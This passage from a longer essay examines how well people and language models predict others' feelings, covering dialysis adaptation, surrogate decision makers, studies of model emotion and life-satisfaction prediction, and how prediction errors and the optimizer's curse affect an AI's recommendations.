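The dialysis patients believed that they would have been much happier without kidney disease, at 1.16, but the healthy people averaged only 0.83. Riis and colleagues take this as a sign that the patients had not noticed how much they had adapted. In 2008, Dylan Smith and colleagues followed patients who received a kidney transplant. Their quality of life improved, but by less than they had predicted. Afterwards they remembered their lives before the transplant as worse than they had rated them at the time, so even people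 who have lived through both states can be unreliable about the earlier one.

### Whether patients use the scale differently

Adaptation changes how a person feels, while scale recalibration changes only the number or word she uses for a feeling. After two years on dialysis, a patient might enjoy a quiet evening more than before, or enjoy it exactly as much but call it "very pleasant" instead of "slightly pleasant" because her standards have fallen. Either change would raise her ratings, but only the first would make her life better by the adding-up rule.

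People do recalibrate rating scales. In 2005, Peter Ubel and colleagues asked older Americans to rate their health from 0 to 100. People gave lower ratings when 100 was described as perfect health for a 20-year-old than when it was described as perfect health for someone their own age. When a scale doesn't specify the comparison, each person has to pick one, and an ill person may pick other ill people.

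Momentary reports do not solve this problem. They rely less on memory and probably leave people less time to polish an answer, but the patient still has to decide what "pleasant" means. Riis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out recalibration.

There are two reasons to doubt that the gap between patients' and healthy people's ratings comes from recalibration, meaning that the two groups use the same numbers to mean different things. In an online study by Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2003), the gap between people who had a condition and people who imagined it was larger when the points on the scale were clearly defined. If vague scales had caused the gap, clear definitions should have shrunk it. Heather Lacey and colleagues also found that the gap persisted on measures that recalibration can't affect. When people rank dialysis against blindness, for example, they don't use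 numbers whose meaning could differ. Rankings can show that patients and healthy people disagree, but not by how much.

The size of the gap in the dialysis study is another reason to doubt that recalibration explains all of it. Healthy people's forecast was 1.08 points below the patients' momentary reports, more than a full step on a five-option scale. For recalibration to explain the whole gap, patients who chose "slightly pleasant" would typically have to be feeling what a healthy person would call neutral or worse. A smaller shift is easier to believe, but a shift of half a step would leave more than half of the gap unexplained.

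One detail of the study does fit recalibration. The patients reported no more tiredness than the healthy people (both averaged 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 6), although many patients asked to fill in the short questionnaire during dialysis were too tired to do so. Perhaps they had come to call a higher level of fatigue normal. Or they may have been exhausted during treatment and fairly well at other times, which an average over the week would hide. *Unraveling fatigue in hemodialysis patients* (2020) suggests that dialysis patients' later ratings can overstate the fatigue they report in real time, so the result can depend on when patients rate their fatigue.

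Part of the gap may arise because the healthy people underrated their own lives. They remembered their week as 0.23 points worse than they had reported at the time, and someone who underrates ordinary life will probably underrate a patient's life too. That would explain only about a fifth of the gap. Most of the rest probably arises because they failed to foresee how a patient's ordinary days feel.

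### Doctors

Doctors also have a bleak view of life with a disability, though they have met many more patients than the public has. Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues (2021) surveyed 714 American doctors, and 82% said that people with a significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people. But when Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities, 54% of those with serious ones described their quality of life as good or excellent.

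The two figures don't contradict each other, since a life can be good and still be worse than it would have been. Lucas's results even suggest that the doctors were right about the direction of the average change in life satisfaction. But the survey covered only the direction of the change, not its size. A doctor who believes disability makes life slightly worse and one who believes it makes life hardly worth living would give the same answer, but they might advise a newly injured patient very differently.

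Doctors can also misjudge how patients want their suffering spread over time. Barkan recalls a drug company representative who was promoting a kidney cancer treatment that patients took for 30 days without a break. Patients took the standard drug in three ten-day courses, with two months' rest after each. The representative said that the drugs worked equally well and that patients preferred to get the suffering over with, but that doctors thought it inhumane to give them no rest. Although the representative was trying to sell the drug, the story shows how a doctor can know how many bad days a treatment involves and still be wrong about which schedule patients would find easier.

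People more often underestimate others' pain than overestimate it. In a 1992 review, Mirjam Sprangers and Neil Aaronson found that doctors and nurses tended to rate patients' pain as less intense than the patients did. Doctors, nurses and relatives all tended to rate patients' overall quality of life lower than the patients did. Ratings were more accurate for concrete things that others could see. Observers make similar errors about wheelchairs and loneliness, overrating the effect of a visible condition on a person's whole life and underrating a feeling they can't see.

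A patient's race can also affect how others estimate their pain. Kelly Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave 222 white American medical students and residents descriptions of a Black patient and a white patient with painful conditions such as a kidney stone. About half endorsed at least one false belief about biological differences, for example that Black people have thicker skin. Those who endorsed more of these beliefs rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's and made less accurate treatment recommendations. Those who endorsed few or none did not show this bias. Because the patients were fictional, the ratings can't be compared with a true level of pain, but there was no medical reason for the difference.

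### Relatives

When a patient can't decide for herself, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative, who decides for her. David Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) pooled 16 studies in which about 2,600 pairs of patients and surrogates considered hypothetical treatment choices, such as whether the patient would want to be resuscitated. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed her wishes with them beforehand.

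Discussion didn't help, even though asking helped the couples a lot, perhaps because the couples discussed the same statements the researchers then tested them on. A patient who has told her son that she doesn't want to be a burden has said little about whether she would accept a ventilator for two weeks. If so, an AI that helps families prepare should ask about specific situations.

Shalowitz and colleagues measured how well surrogates predict treatment choices, which AI tools now also try to predict, but predicting choices is different from predicting feelings. A daughter may know that her father would refuse dialysis but not how he would feel on it. His refusal may rest on a mistaken forecast, like the −0.38 that healthy people gave. If so, a surrogate who predicts his choice perfectly will reproduce the error. Respecting the choice may still be right, but an AI should not treat it as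 evidence that he would be miserable.

### Which errors averaging removes

An AI developer who wants labels for how people feel in various situations can ask many observers and average their answers. If observers share an error of size *b*, and their individual errors are independent with standard deviation *τ*, the average of *n* forecasts has an expected squared error of

*b*² + *τ*²/*n*.

In the dialysis study, *b* was 1.08 and the healthy people's forecasts had a standard deviation of about 0.77. A single healthy person's forecast of the patients' average mood would typically be off by about 1.33 points (√(1.17 + 0.59)). Averaging the forecasts of 100 people would reduce the error only to about 1.08 points. The developer would see the average barely change as more people joined, and might mistake this stability for accuracy.

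The neglect of adaptation and the focusing illusion look like shared errors. Californians and Midwesterners made nearly the same mistake about California, and even patients seem to overlook how far they have adapted. Observers also all lack access to feelings that people hide. A model that learned from their judgements would tend to overestimate the misery caused by visible conditions and underestimate the misery caused by private ones, and testing it against more such judgements would not reveal the problem.

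Other errors depend on who is judging whom. The effects of thirst and cold should mostly average out because they affect different observers at different times, but the effects of racial attitudes may not, because many observers from the same group can hold similar attitudes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Implicit Racial Attitudes Influence Perceived Emotional Intensity on Other-Race Faces*, found that Chinese participants with a stronger automatic bias against white people saw more intense anger, fear and sadness in white faces, but not more happiness. Among Hoffman's medical students, by contrast, false beliefs about race were associated with seeing less pain. So a developer can't correct for prejudice by adjusting every rating of an outsider in the same direction.

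Research on these errors has often relied on observers from only one group, and the training data may have the same gap. *Interpreting the Intensity of Vocal Emotions Across Cultures* examines a claim that people see stronger emotions in members of their own group. In the 12 earlier studies behind that claim, white observers judged white and Arab faces, but no Arab observers judged either. The studies therefore couldn't show whether people see stronger emotions in their own group or everyone sees stronger emotions in the white faces. Developers who recruit labellers from several groups, and have each group judge people from all of them, can at least detect whether the groups judge differently. To find out which group is more accurate, they also need the people in the pictures to report what they felt.

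## How well language models predict people's feelings

A language model can predict how almost anyone would feel about almost anything. It learned to do this largely from text in which people describe their own feelings and guess at those of others, so its predictions could resemble either. Researchers can check them in three ways:

- An observer test compares a model's answers with other people's judgements of how someone feels.
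- A self-report test compares them with what people say about their own feelings.
- A forecast test compares predictions made before an event with what people report once it happens.

An AI that weighs outcomes needs a model that does well on forecast tests, and a good score on an observer test doesn't show that it will. In the dialysis study, healthy people expected patients' average mood to be unpleasant, but the patients reported a pleasant one. A model that gave the healthy people's answer would agree with the observers and still be wrong about the patients. Self-report tests come closer to what the AI needs, but they often describe something that has already happened and include hints about how the person reacted.

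### Agreeing with observers

*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) compared 567 people with three language models from 2023 and 2024 on 1,280 questions about invented characters in short stories. One story explains which of two colleges Amy wanted to attend, whether she thought she could influence the decision, and which college accepted her. The reader picks her emotion from four options. In stories like Amy's, participants picked the same emotion as the majority of the others 64% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the majority 62% of the time. In another set of stories, Claude was better than the typical participant at working out what had happened from the character's emotion (89% against 76%).

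Amy is fictional, so nobody can check whether she was really disappointed. In stories about whether an outcome was safe and expected, the emotion that psychological theory assigned matched the majority's choice only 41% of the time. A high score on this test shows that a model can predict how people usually reason about emotions. That reasoning can be wrong even when people share it, as with dialysis and California.

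Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, compared GPT-4's interpretations of writers' emotions with ratings by the writers themselves and by outside readers. GPT-4's interpretations were closer to the readers' ratings. The researchers suggest that the average observer's view may be more useful for many applications when nothing is known about the individual. That may be true for an app that only has to respond tactfully, but an AI that weighs outcomes by how people experience them needs the writer's own rating.

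Newer models' judgments about emotions also seem more clear-cut than people's. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) compared how 72 Americans and eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rated 270 imagined situations on 17 aspects, such as how pleasant each was and how much effort it took. Each description named the emotion. The models' ratings differed less between situations with the same emotion, and more between different emotions, than people's did. Different models also agreed with each other more closely than different groups of people did, and telling the models to answer as particular kinds of people didn't remove the pattern. A model like this might predict typical grief for a woman who is also relieved that her mother's long illness is over.

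### What viewers felt

In *GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels*, a master's thesis by Suominen (2026), 519 participants watched clips of about ten seconds, mostly from Hollywood films, and rated how strongly each clip made them feel a given emotion. The ratings covered 48 emotions and related qualities, and ten people rated each clip on each quality. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, received eight still frames from each clip and a transcript of any speech. It answered the same questions ten times, and Suominen averaged its answers.

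The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with viewers' average ratings for one set of 234 clips and 0.77 for another set of 120 silent clips. The model couldn't have memorised those viewers' ratings, because nobody had published them. For 300 photographs the correlation was 0.80, but those human ratings came from an older study with 124 volunteers.

For a typical emotion in the larger set of clips, GPT-4.1 correlated 0.65 with the average of ten viewers. One group of five viewers correlated only 0.62 with another group of five, so the model may appear to have done better than a group of people. However, an average of ten viewers contains less random noise than an average of five, which makes it easier to predict. If two single viewers' ratings correlate at *r*, the averages of two groups of *k* viewers should correlate at about

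*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The figure of 0.62 for groups of five implies an *r* of about 0.25, so a new group of five would have correlated about 0.69 with the average of ten. By this rough estimate, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a group of four new viewers on the larger set and a group of three on the silent clips. This is still a good result, since the model received only a few frames, without music or tone of voice.

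However, this result is for an audience's average ratings, and a single viewer's ratings typically correlated only 0.43 with the average of the others. Some of the variation between viewers is noise, and some reflects real differences in what moves people, which GPT-4.1 had no information to predict. The clips were also too short to involve adaptation, which observers tend to overlook.

Models may be worse at predicting arousal, meaning how calm or excited something makes a person feel, than happiness. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, had several models rate words and photographs that people had already rated. Correlations with people's average ratings ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 for happiness and from 0.59 to 0.81 for arousal. The human ratings were public, so some may have been in the models' training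 data. GPT-4.1 also overestimated arousal in Suominen's photographs, typically by 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

### People's own words for their feelings

*Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on individuals' emotions instead of averages. The researchers collected 33,679 Reddit posts in which people named their own emotions, in phrases such as "I feel afraid". They deleted the emotion word and asked 14 language models to fill it in. The benchmark, EXPRESS, contains 251 emotion words, and its posts average 259 words.

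GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did best overall. It gave the author's exact word 31% of the time, or 36% after seeing four similar posts with the answers filled in. Requiring an exact match is harsh, because "thankful" and "grateful" mean nearly the same, so the researchers also described each word by ten features, such as whether it involves anger or fear and whether it is positive or negative. "Angry" and "furious" share all ten, so they count as a match. GPT-4o matched all ten features 39% of the time without examples and 44% with them.

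Some of the errors would matter to an AI that adds up feelings. The models often answered "angry" where the author had written "furious", and "afraid" where the author had written "terrified". They also overused a few words, such as "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "frustrated". Asking models to reason step by step didn't help and made most of them worse.

Three emotion experts then read 213 posts for which GPT-4o's word and the author's differed in at least one of the ten features, without knowing which word was which. A majority preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89, and judged the two equally good for 5. There was no majority for the other 22. By the experts' judgment, GPT-4o did slightly better on these posts than the people who had the feelings, although it was wrong about all of them if the authors' own words are taken as correct.

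Many of the posts could be read in more than one way, since the experts all agreed on only 36% of them. An author can also choose a careless word or, as Haybron's doubts about self-knowledge suggest, misjudge her own mood. But an expert reader's disagreement with an author isn't good evidence that the author was wrong, because she knows more about her day than she put in the post.

The EXPRESS results don't show how well GPT-4o would forecast people's feelings, because the people in the dataset wrote after the event and often described their reactions at length. One wrote that he had won a film role and was now scared that the director would discover his lack of experience. Someone predicting beforehand how this man would feel about winning the role would have to foresee that worry.

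### Life satisfaction around the world

Researchers can use surveys to compare models' predictions with people's overall judgements of their lives. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) used the World Values Survey, in which people rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 10. They gave four models descriptions of 64,000 people in 64 countries, with details such as income, health and marital status, and asked the models to predict each person's rating.

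The models' average error ranged from 1.57 points for GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 to 1.80 for Gemma 3. Ordinary regression, a much simpler statistical method, had an average error of 1.37, but it had the advantage of being fitted to other people's life-satisfaction ratings from the same survey. A developer with access to such ratings would still have done better with the regression than with any of these models.

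The models also gave some characteristics the wrong weight. In the survey, people with higher incomes and people who felt free to run their own lives were more satisfied, and all four models underestimated both differences. Three of the models overestimated the benefit of education, and all four overestimated the effects of poor health and unemployment, much as human observers overestimate the effects of visible misfortunes.

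The researchers suspect that the models partly follow associations between words. To test this, they showed the models fabricated research papers which claimed, for example, that hearing unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion had opposite effects on life satisfaction. They then asked about people the papers didn't mention, whose descriptions fell between the two in meaning. The predictions of three of the four models shifted smoothly between the two effects, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's shifted much less. Similar wording can be a useful clue when no evidence is available, but it could mislead an AI about two illnesses that sound alike but feel very different.

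These models are now well out of date. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested six newer ones in September 2026 on 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. This study measured how much predictions varied between people. The table shows the average standard deviation within income groups, and how much average life satisfaction rose with each of the survey's ten income steps.

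| Source | Spread within income groups | Rise per income step |
|---|---|---|
| People's own ratings | 2.17 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 0.26 |

All six models slightly exaggerated the difference in satisfaction between richer and poorer people. Their predictions also varied much less than people's ratings, a pattern researchers call compression. But like the ratings, the predictions varied more among poorer people than among richer people. After adjustment for the overall spread in each source, this variation declined with income at almost the same rate for Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek as for people, and more steeply for the other four models.

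Powdthavee then used Claude and 2,000 of the profiles to investigate where this pattern came from. When he deleted income from every profile, the decline barely changed (−0.054 per step instead of −0.055). When he changed only the stated income, predicted satisfaction rose by 0.15 points per step, but the spread of the predictions did not decline overall. The pattern therefore seems to come mostly from other details in the profiles, such as education, occupation and material hardship.

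The second experiment resembles what an AI adviser does when it predicts how a raise would affect someone. But nobody can check the 0.15, because the survey didn't record what happened to the same people when their incomes changed.

### Why good predictions vary less than people do

Some compression is unavoidable when people with the same profile give different answers. Suppose a survey contains two equally common profiles. Among people with profile A, half rate their lives 4 and half rate them 8. Among people with profile B, half answer 6 and half answer 10. If a model is given only the profiles, the predictions with the smallest average squared error are the averages, 6 for A and 8 for B. These predictions have a standard deviation of 1, while people's answers have one of 2.24, so the predictions are compressed by 55%, about as much as DeepSeek's.

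The law of total variance states this in general. If *Y* is a person's rating and *X* is what the model knows about them, then

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *X*)].

The left-hand side is how much people's ratings vary in total. E[*Y* | *X*] is the average rating of people with a given profile. A correct prediction would equal that average, so the first term on the right is how much correct predictions vary. The second is how much ratings vary among people with the same profile. In the example, the equation is 5 = 1 + 4. Correct predictions therefore vary less than ratings do, unless people with the same profile always give the same rating.

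Powdthavee found that regression compressed the ratings too. He asked each model for the rating that the person would "most likely" give, which isn't always the average, so the law applies only approximately. It is still a reason to doubt that the least compressed model is the best. If the predictions were correct averages, the spread of GPT-5.6 Luna's would imply that the profiles account for about 16% of the variation within income groups, and the spread of Gemini's would imply 57%. Both models saw the same profiles, so they can't both be right. Gemini might have used more of the information in the profiles, or its predictions might vary too much.

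Compression becomes an error when someone treats the predictions as simulated people. In the example, a quarter of the people rate their lives 4, but the lowest prediction is 6. A government or an AI that used the predictions to choose whom to help would find no unhappy people. A model can restore the missing variation by giving each simulated person a random rating from the range that fits their profile, such as 4 or 8 for someone with profile A. But this doubles the average squared error for individuals, from 4 to 8, because the random rating is often 8 for someone who answers 4. A developer therefore needs average predictions to advise one person and the full range of likely ratings to describe a population.

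Checking predictions against people's average ratings is a better way to detect faults than comparing the spread of the predictions with the spread of the ratings. When the model predicts an 8, people's ratings should average 8. If they average 9, and ratings average 3 when the model predicts a 4, the predictions are too compressed. If the averages are 7 and 5 instead, the predictions are too spread out. People's forecasts of their own days were too spread out in the study by Moeck and colleagues.

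Correct predictions should also match the average of any group that the profile identifies. The older models that Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested failed to do this. After adjustment for personal circumstances, life satisfaction in different countries ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The models mostly predicted differences within half a point, even though the profiles included where each person lived. They placed Mexico, Colombia and Peru near or below the American level, although people there reported much higher satisfaction. The law of total variance doesn't justify this compression, and an AI with the same fault would systematically misjudge people in those countries.

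### Expecting people to be rational

Models can also mispredict what people will choose, which matters if an AI infers feelings from choices. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked five models to predict which gamble a person would pick in thousands of choices, such as between a certain $5 and a 50% chance of $10. A simple rule for such choices is to pick the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability.

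People's choices correlated 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of those choices correlated 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with what people chose. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict how monkeys would choose, and those predictions matched people's choices more closely than its predictions about people did.

In another experiment, the models saw 47 choices between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. People had done the same task in an earlier study, and their rankings were almost exactly what one would expect if they assumed that others choose rationally. GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. As in EXPRESS, GPT-4o agreed well with people who were judging someone else and less well with the people whose minds it was trying to predict. An AI that assumes people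 choose rationally would probably interpret the commuter's habit of taking the train as a sign that she enjoys it.

These were models from 2024. Two studies from 2026 found that newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, make nearly rational choices themselves. In *Sparks of Rationality*, such models maximised expected gains unless instructed otherwise. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, leading reasoning models chose more like a rational decision maker than people did. But a model that chooses rationally could still correctly predict that people won't, so these studies don't show whether newer models make the same mistake.

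Information about an individual may improve a model's predictions. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted people's choices better when it had seen their earlier ones. A model can learn from earlier choices that a particular person avoids risk, instead of assuming that she follows the same rule as everyone else.

### Models of one person

A digital twin is a model built to answer new questions as one particular person would. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from their answers to the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. Three models with publicly available weights then answered 183 new questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was 0.59.

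The 78.8% measures how close the twins' answers came on each question's scale, not how often they were exactly right. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answered 6 when the person had answered 5 would score 83%. A model can score well by this measure without any information about the person. If half of a group answered 3 and the other half 5, a model that answered 4 for everyone would also score 83%, even though its answers wouldn't distinguish between any two people.

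Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a 2025 study by Peng and colleagues in which almost exactly this happened:

| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A detailed record of survey answers | 74.8% |
| Demographic information only | 74.6% |
| Nothing | 73.4% |
| Nothing, with random answers | 62.9% |

Giving the twins the detailed record raised accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over giving them no information about the person, and their answers had a correlation of 0.20 with people's. The correlation of 0.59 in the German study is therefore more impressive than its accuracy. But that survey covers everything from jobs to household equipment, so the result isn't specifically about feelings.

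Other work suggests that the kind of information matters. Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe a study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. Twins built from the interviews scored 0.83 on a general social survey, compared with 0.74 for twins built from demographic information alone. The researchers calculated these scores by dividing each twin's accuracy by how consistently the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. In the German study, a record of the person's past answers worked better than a written summary of them, and more answers helped, though with diminishing returns.

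Social media posts seem to be less useful. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 and three other older models read people's posts and fill in a personality questionnaire for them. Reading the posts didn't consistently make the answers more accurate, and neither did reading more of them. The models did best on people with average personalities and often missed those at the extremes. An AI with access to years of someone's messages may therefore describe her less accurately than one that has asked her a few dozen good questions.

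Some researchers want to use similar models in hospitals, for patients who can no longer decide for themselves. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* explains that often no single option is medically best, so the right choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in various situations and record details such as their age, education and religion. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would most likely want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version that would use language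 models and information about the individual patient.

Such a predictor is hard to test. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* points out that nobody can find out what patients want once they are incapacitated, so most studies ask them beforehand about hypothetical situations. A predictor that matches those answers repeats any mistakes in them, as does a relative who predicts them accurately.

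A predictor can also score well by always giving the most common answer. Suppose 80% of patients would refuse a ventilator in a certain situation. A program that always answered "refuse" would be right 80% of the time, which is better than relatives do in most studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* puts relatives' median agreement with patients at 71%. But the program would be wrong about every patient who wanted the ventilator, so a useful test would also report how often the predictor recognises patients with unusual wishes.

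### Feelings that haven't happened yet

A model usually forecasts a feeling by giving an imagined outcome a number, which can depend on how the question is asked. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), ten models rated how gains and losses of money would feel, from −50 to 50. When they saw one outcome at a time, most of the models rated gains as more intense than losses of the same size. Gemini 3 Flash gave gains of £6 to £12 the highest possible rating, but rated equally large losses only about halfway down the scale. People in a similar experiment had rated gains and losses as about equally intense. When two of the models rated many outcomes together, their ratings became almost proportional to the amount of money, and the general bias towards gains disappeared.

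The models rated the outcomes as if they would experience them themselves, so this doesn't test how well they predict a user's feelings. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) has the same limitation. It found that several OpenAI models gave happiness ratings with a higher baseline than people's. Both results are a reason to check whether a model's predictions for users change when it considers the options separately instead of together. If the predictions change, an AI could recommend a risky investment in one conversation and advise against it in another, even with the same information about the user.

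Repeated reports from the same person could correct some of these errors. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) reviews tools that use language models to help people follow and reflect on their emotions in daily life. An AI with such a record could combine it with a prediction from the person's profile. If she has given *n* independent ratings, the weight on her own average should be

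*w* = *n* / (*n* + *σ*²/*τ*²),

where *σ* is the standard deviation of her ratings around her usual level and *τ* is the typical error of the profile-based prediction of that level.

Suppose *σ* is 16 and *τ* is 12 on a scale from 0 to 100. After seven ratings, *w* is about 0.8. If those ratings average 50 and the profile suggested 62, the best estimate of her usual level is about 52. A week of ratings therefore makes the profile nearly irrelevant for estimating her usual level. A language model would then be useful mainly for predicting how a particular event will move her from that level. The life-satisfaction studies don't measure this ability, because they compare different people at one time.

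None of these studies asks a language model and a person to forecast the same future feeling and then compares both forecasts with what the person reports. Whether current models can predict people's feelings better than people can themselves therefore seems to be an open question. A direct test could work as follows:

1. A person describes an event that is about to happen and predicts how she will feel.
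2. The model makes its own prediction from the same description, without seeing hers.
3. She gives momentary reports during the event and in the weeks after it.
4. Researchers compare both predictions with her reports, and also with some simple alternatives, such as her usual level of feeling.

The simple alternatives matter because people's own forecasts are often too extreme and therefore easy to beat. The woman described earlier expected tomorrow to be a 68, and correcting for her past errors lowered that forecast to 50.2. If the day turned out to be a 51, a model that predicted 52 would be far closer than she was, but the corrected forecast would be slightly closer still. The model would be worth using only if it beat the corrected forecast over many events, or if combining the two worked better than either alone.

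Such a test would be most informative for events that outsiders are known to misjudge, such as starting dialysis. A model that had mostly learned what healthy people imagine would predict that patients are in a bad mood most days, while one that had learned from patients' accounts would predict a fairly good mood.

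## How prediction errors change an AI's decisions

An error in predicting feelings does harm only if it changes what the AI does, so an AI can predict badly and still recommend the right option. It can also predict well on average and recommend the wrong one. The size of the harm depends on how much worse the chosen option is than the right one. Errors also do more damage than an accuracy test would suggest in some ordinary uses of predictions, such as picking the best of many options or searching for people who need help.

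### When an error changes the choice

In the earlier treatment example, treatment A gives a patient 10 years at quality *q* and treatment B gives her 7 years at quality 80. If *q* is truly 54, B is better by 20 points. The table shows how different prediction errors change that lead.

| Error in the AI's predictions | Total for A | Total for B | The AI picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | 560 | B |
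| Every rating is 10 points too high | 640 | 630 | A |
| Every rating is a quarter too high | 675 | 700 | B |
| Only A's rating is 3 points too high | 570 | 560 | A |

Because A lasts three years longer, overstating every year's rating by one point raises A's total by 3 points more than the other option's, so an overstatement above 6.7 points reverses the choice. Exaggerating every rating by the same proportion doesn't change the choice here because it multiplies both totals by the same factor.

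Proportional errors do matter when they affect only one side of a comparison. Suppose moving house would benefit someone by 6 and the upheaval would harm her by 8. The AI estimates the harm correctly from her last move, but it takes the benefit from her own forecast, which is too high by half. It will then weigh 9 against 8 and recommend a move that leaves her worse off by 2.

Many prediction errors don't change decisions. *2-Step Agent* (2026) simulates a decision maker who learns from an AI's predictions. Mistaken beliefs could make the decision maker more confident in a wrong estimate of how well a treatment worked, but they led to harmful decisions only when they pushed the estimate across the threshold for treating.

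One can also calculate how much harm to expect. Let *g* be the true gap between two options, and suppose that the AI's error in estimating this gap is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation *s*. The AI picks the worse option with probability Φ(−*g*/*s*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Each mistake costs *g*, so the expected loss is

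*g* × Φ(−*g*/*s*).

| True gap (*s* = 100) | Chance of the wrong choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 8 |
| 75 | 23% | 17 |
| 200 | 2% | 5 |

The AI chooses wrongly most often when the options are nearly equal, but those mistakes do little harm. The expected loss is largest when the gap between the options is about three-quarters of *s*. To learn how much harm a model's errors do, a developer should therefore measure how much worse its recommendations are than the best available ones, as well as how far its predictions are from people's reports.

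### Picking the option that looks best

An AI that compares many options will tend to choose one that it has overrated, even if its predictions are right on average. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and showed that it comes from choosing the option with the highest prediction. That option is more likely than the others to have been overrated, so on average its outcome will be worse than predicted.

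The table shows the average overrating when all options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The last column assumes the errors have a standard deviation of 10 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Number of options | Overrating of the apparent best, in standard deviations | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 32.4 |

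A person choosing a holiday might seriously consider three places, while an AI could compare a thousand. The longer search may well find her a better holiday, but it will also produce a more inflated prediction of how much she will enjoy it.

The effect is weaker when some options are clearly better than others. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for three options, because a simulation error had made some of the originals too low. When the options' true values were one standard deviation apart, the option that looked best was actually the best 73% of the time, and its value was overestimated by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. When the true values were three standard deviations apart, the option that looked best was the best 98% of the time, and the average overestimate was 0.07 standard deviations.

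If all the options are equal, the overrating disappoints the person but doesn't lead to a worse choice. It can lead to one when the AI already knows one of the options well. Suppose a woman rates life in her own city at 60, and the AI knows this exactly. It also considers ten unfamiliar cities where she would rate her life at 55, and its prediction errors for these have a standard deviation of 10. There is a 97% chance that it will predict a rating above 60 for at least one of them, and its highest prediction will be about 70 on average. The AI will therefore almost always advise her to move, and she will lose 5 points if she does. The blogger titotal describes the same problem with charities in *The best cause will disappoint you*, where a more uncertain option can rank above a better one.

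The curse also makes the AI's predictions harder to test. People usually report how they feel only about the option they chose, so a developer who compares those reports with the AI's predictions will find that the predictions were too high, even if the model has no general bias. People's own forecasts may appear too high for the same reason. Home buyers overestimated how much of their gain in satisfaction would last, but people who overrate a house are also more likely to buy it. Some of their error could therefore come from selection, as well as from any failure to foresee adaptation.

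### Finding people in distress

Predictions that vary too little cause a different problem when a government or company uses them to find people who need help. Suppose life satisfaction is normally distributed with a mean of 7, and an agency wants to contact everyone below 3. If the standard deviation is 2.17, as in people's own ratings within income groups, roughly 33,000 people in a million are below 3. If it is 0.90, as in Claude Sonnet 5's predictions, about 4 in a million are. An agency that applied its cut-off directly to the predictions would miss almost everyone it was looking for.

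The predictions could still be correct averages for people with the same profile. By the law of total variance, people's ratings would then vary around each prediction with a standard deviation of √(2.17² − 0.90²), or about 1.97. The chance of an actual rating below 3 would be 2% for someone with a predicted rating of 7 and 16% for someone with a predicted rating of 5.

The agency could instead contact the 3.3% of people with the lowest predictions, all below about 5.3. By this calculation, about 16% of these people would actually be below 3, five times the rate in the whole population. But the agency would still miss about five-sixths of the people in distress, because their profiles look ordinary.

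A better approach is to calculate each person's chance of being in distress and then decide what chance justifies contacting them. If the benefit of calling someone in distress is ten times the cost of a call, the agency should call anyone whose chance is above 10%. Those are the people with predicted ratings below about 5.5, who make up 5% of the population.

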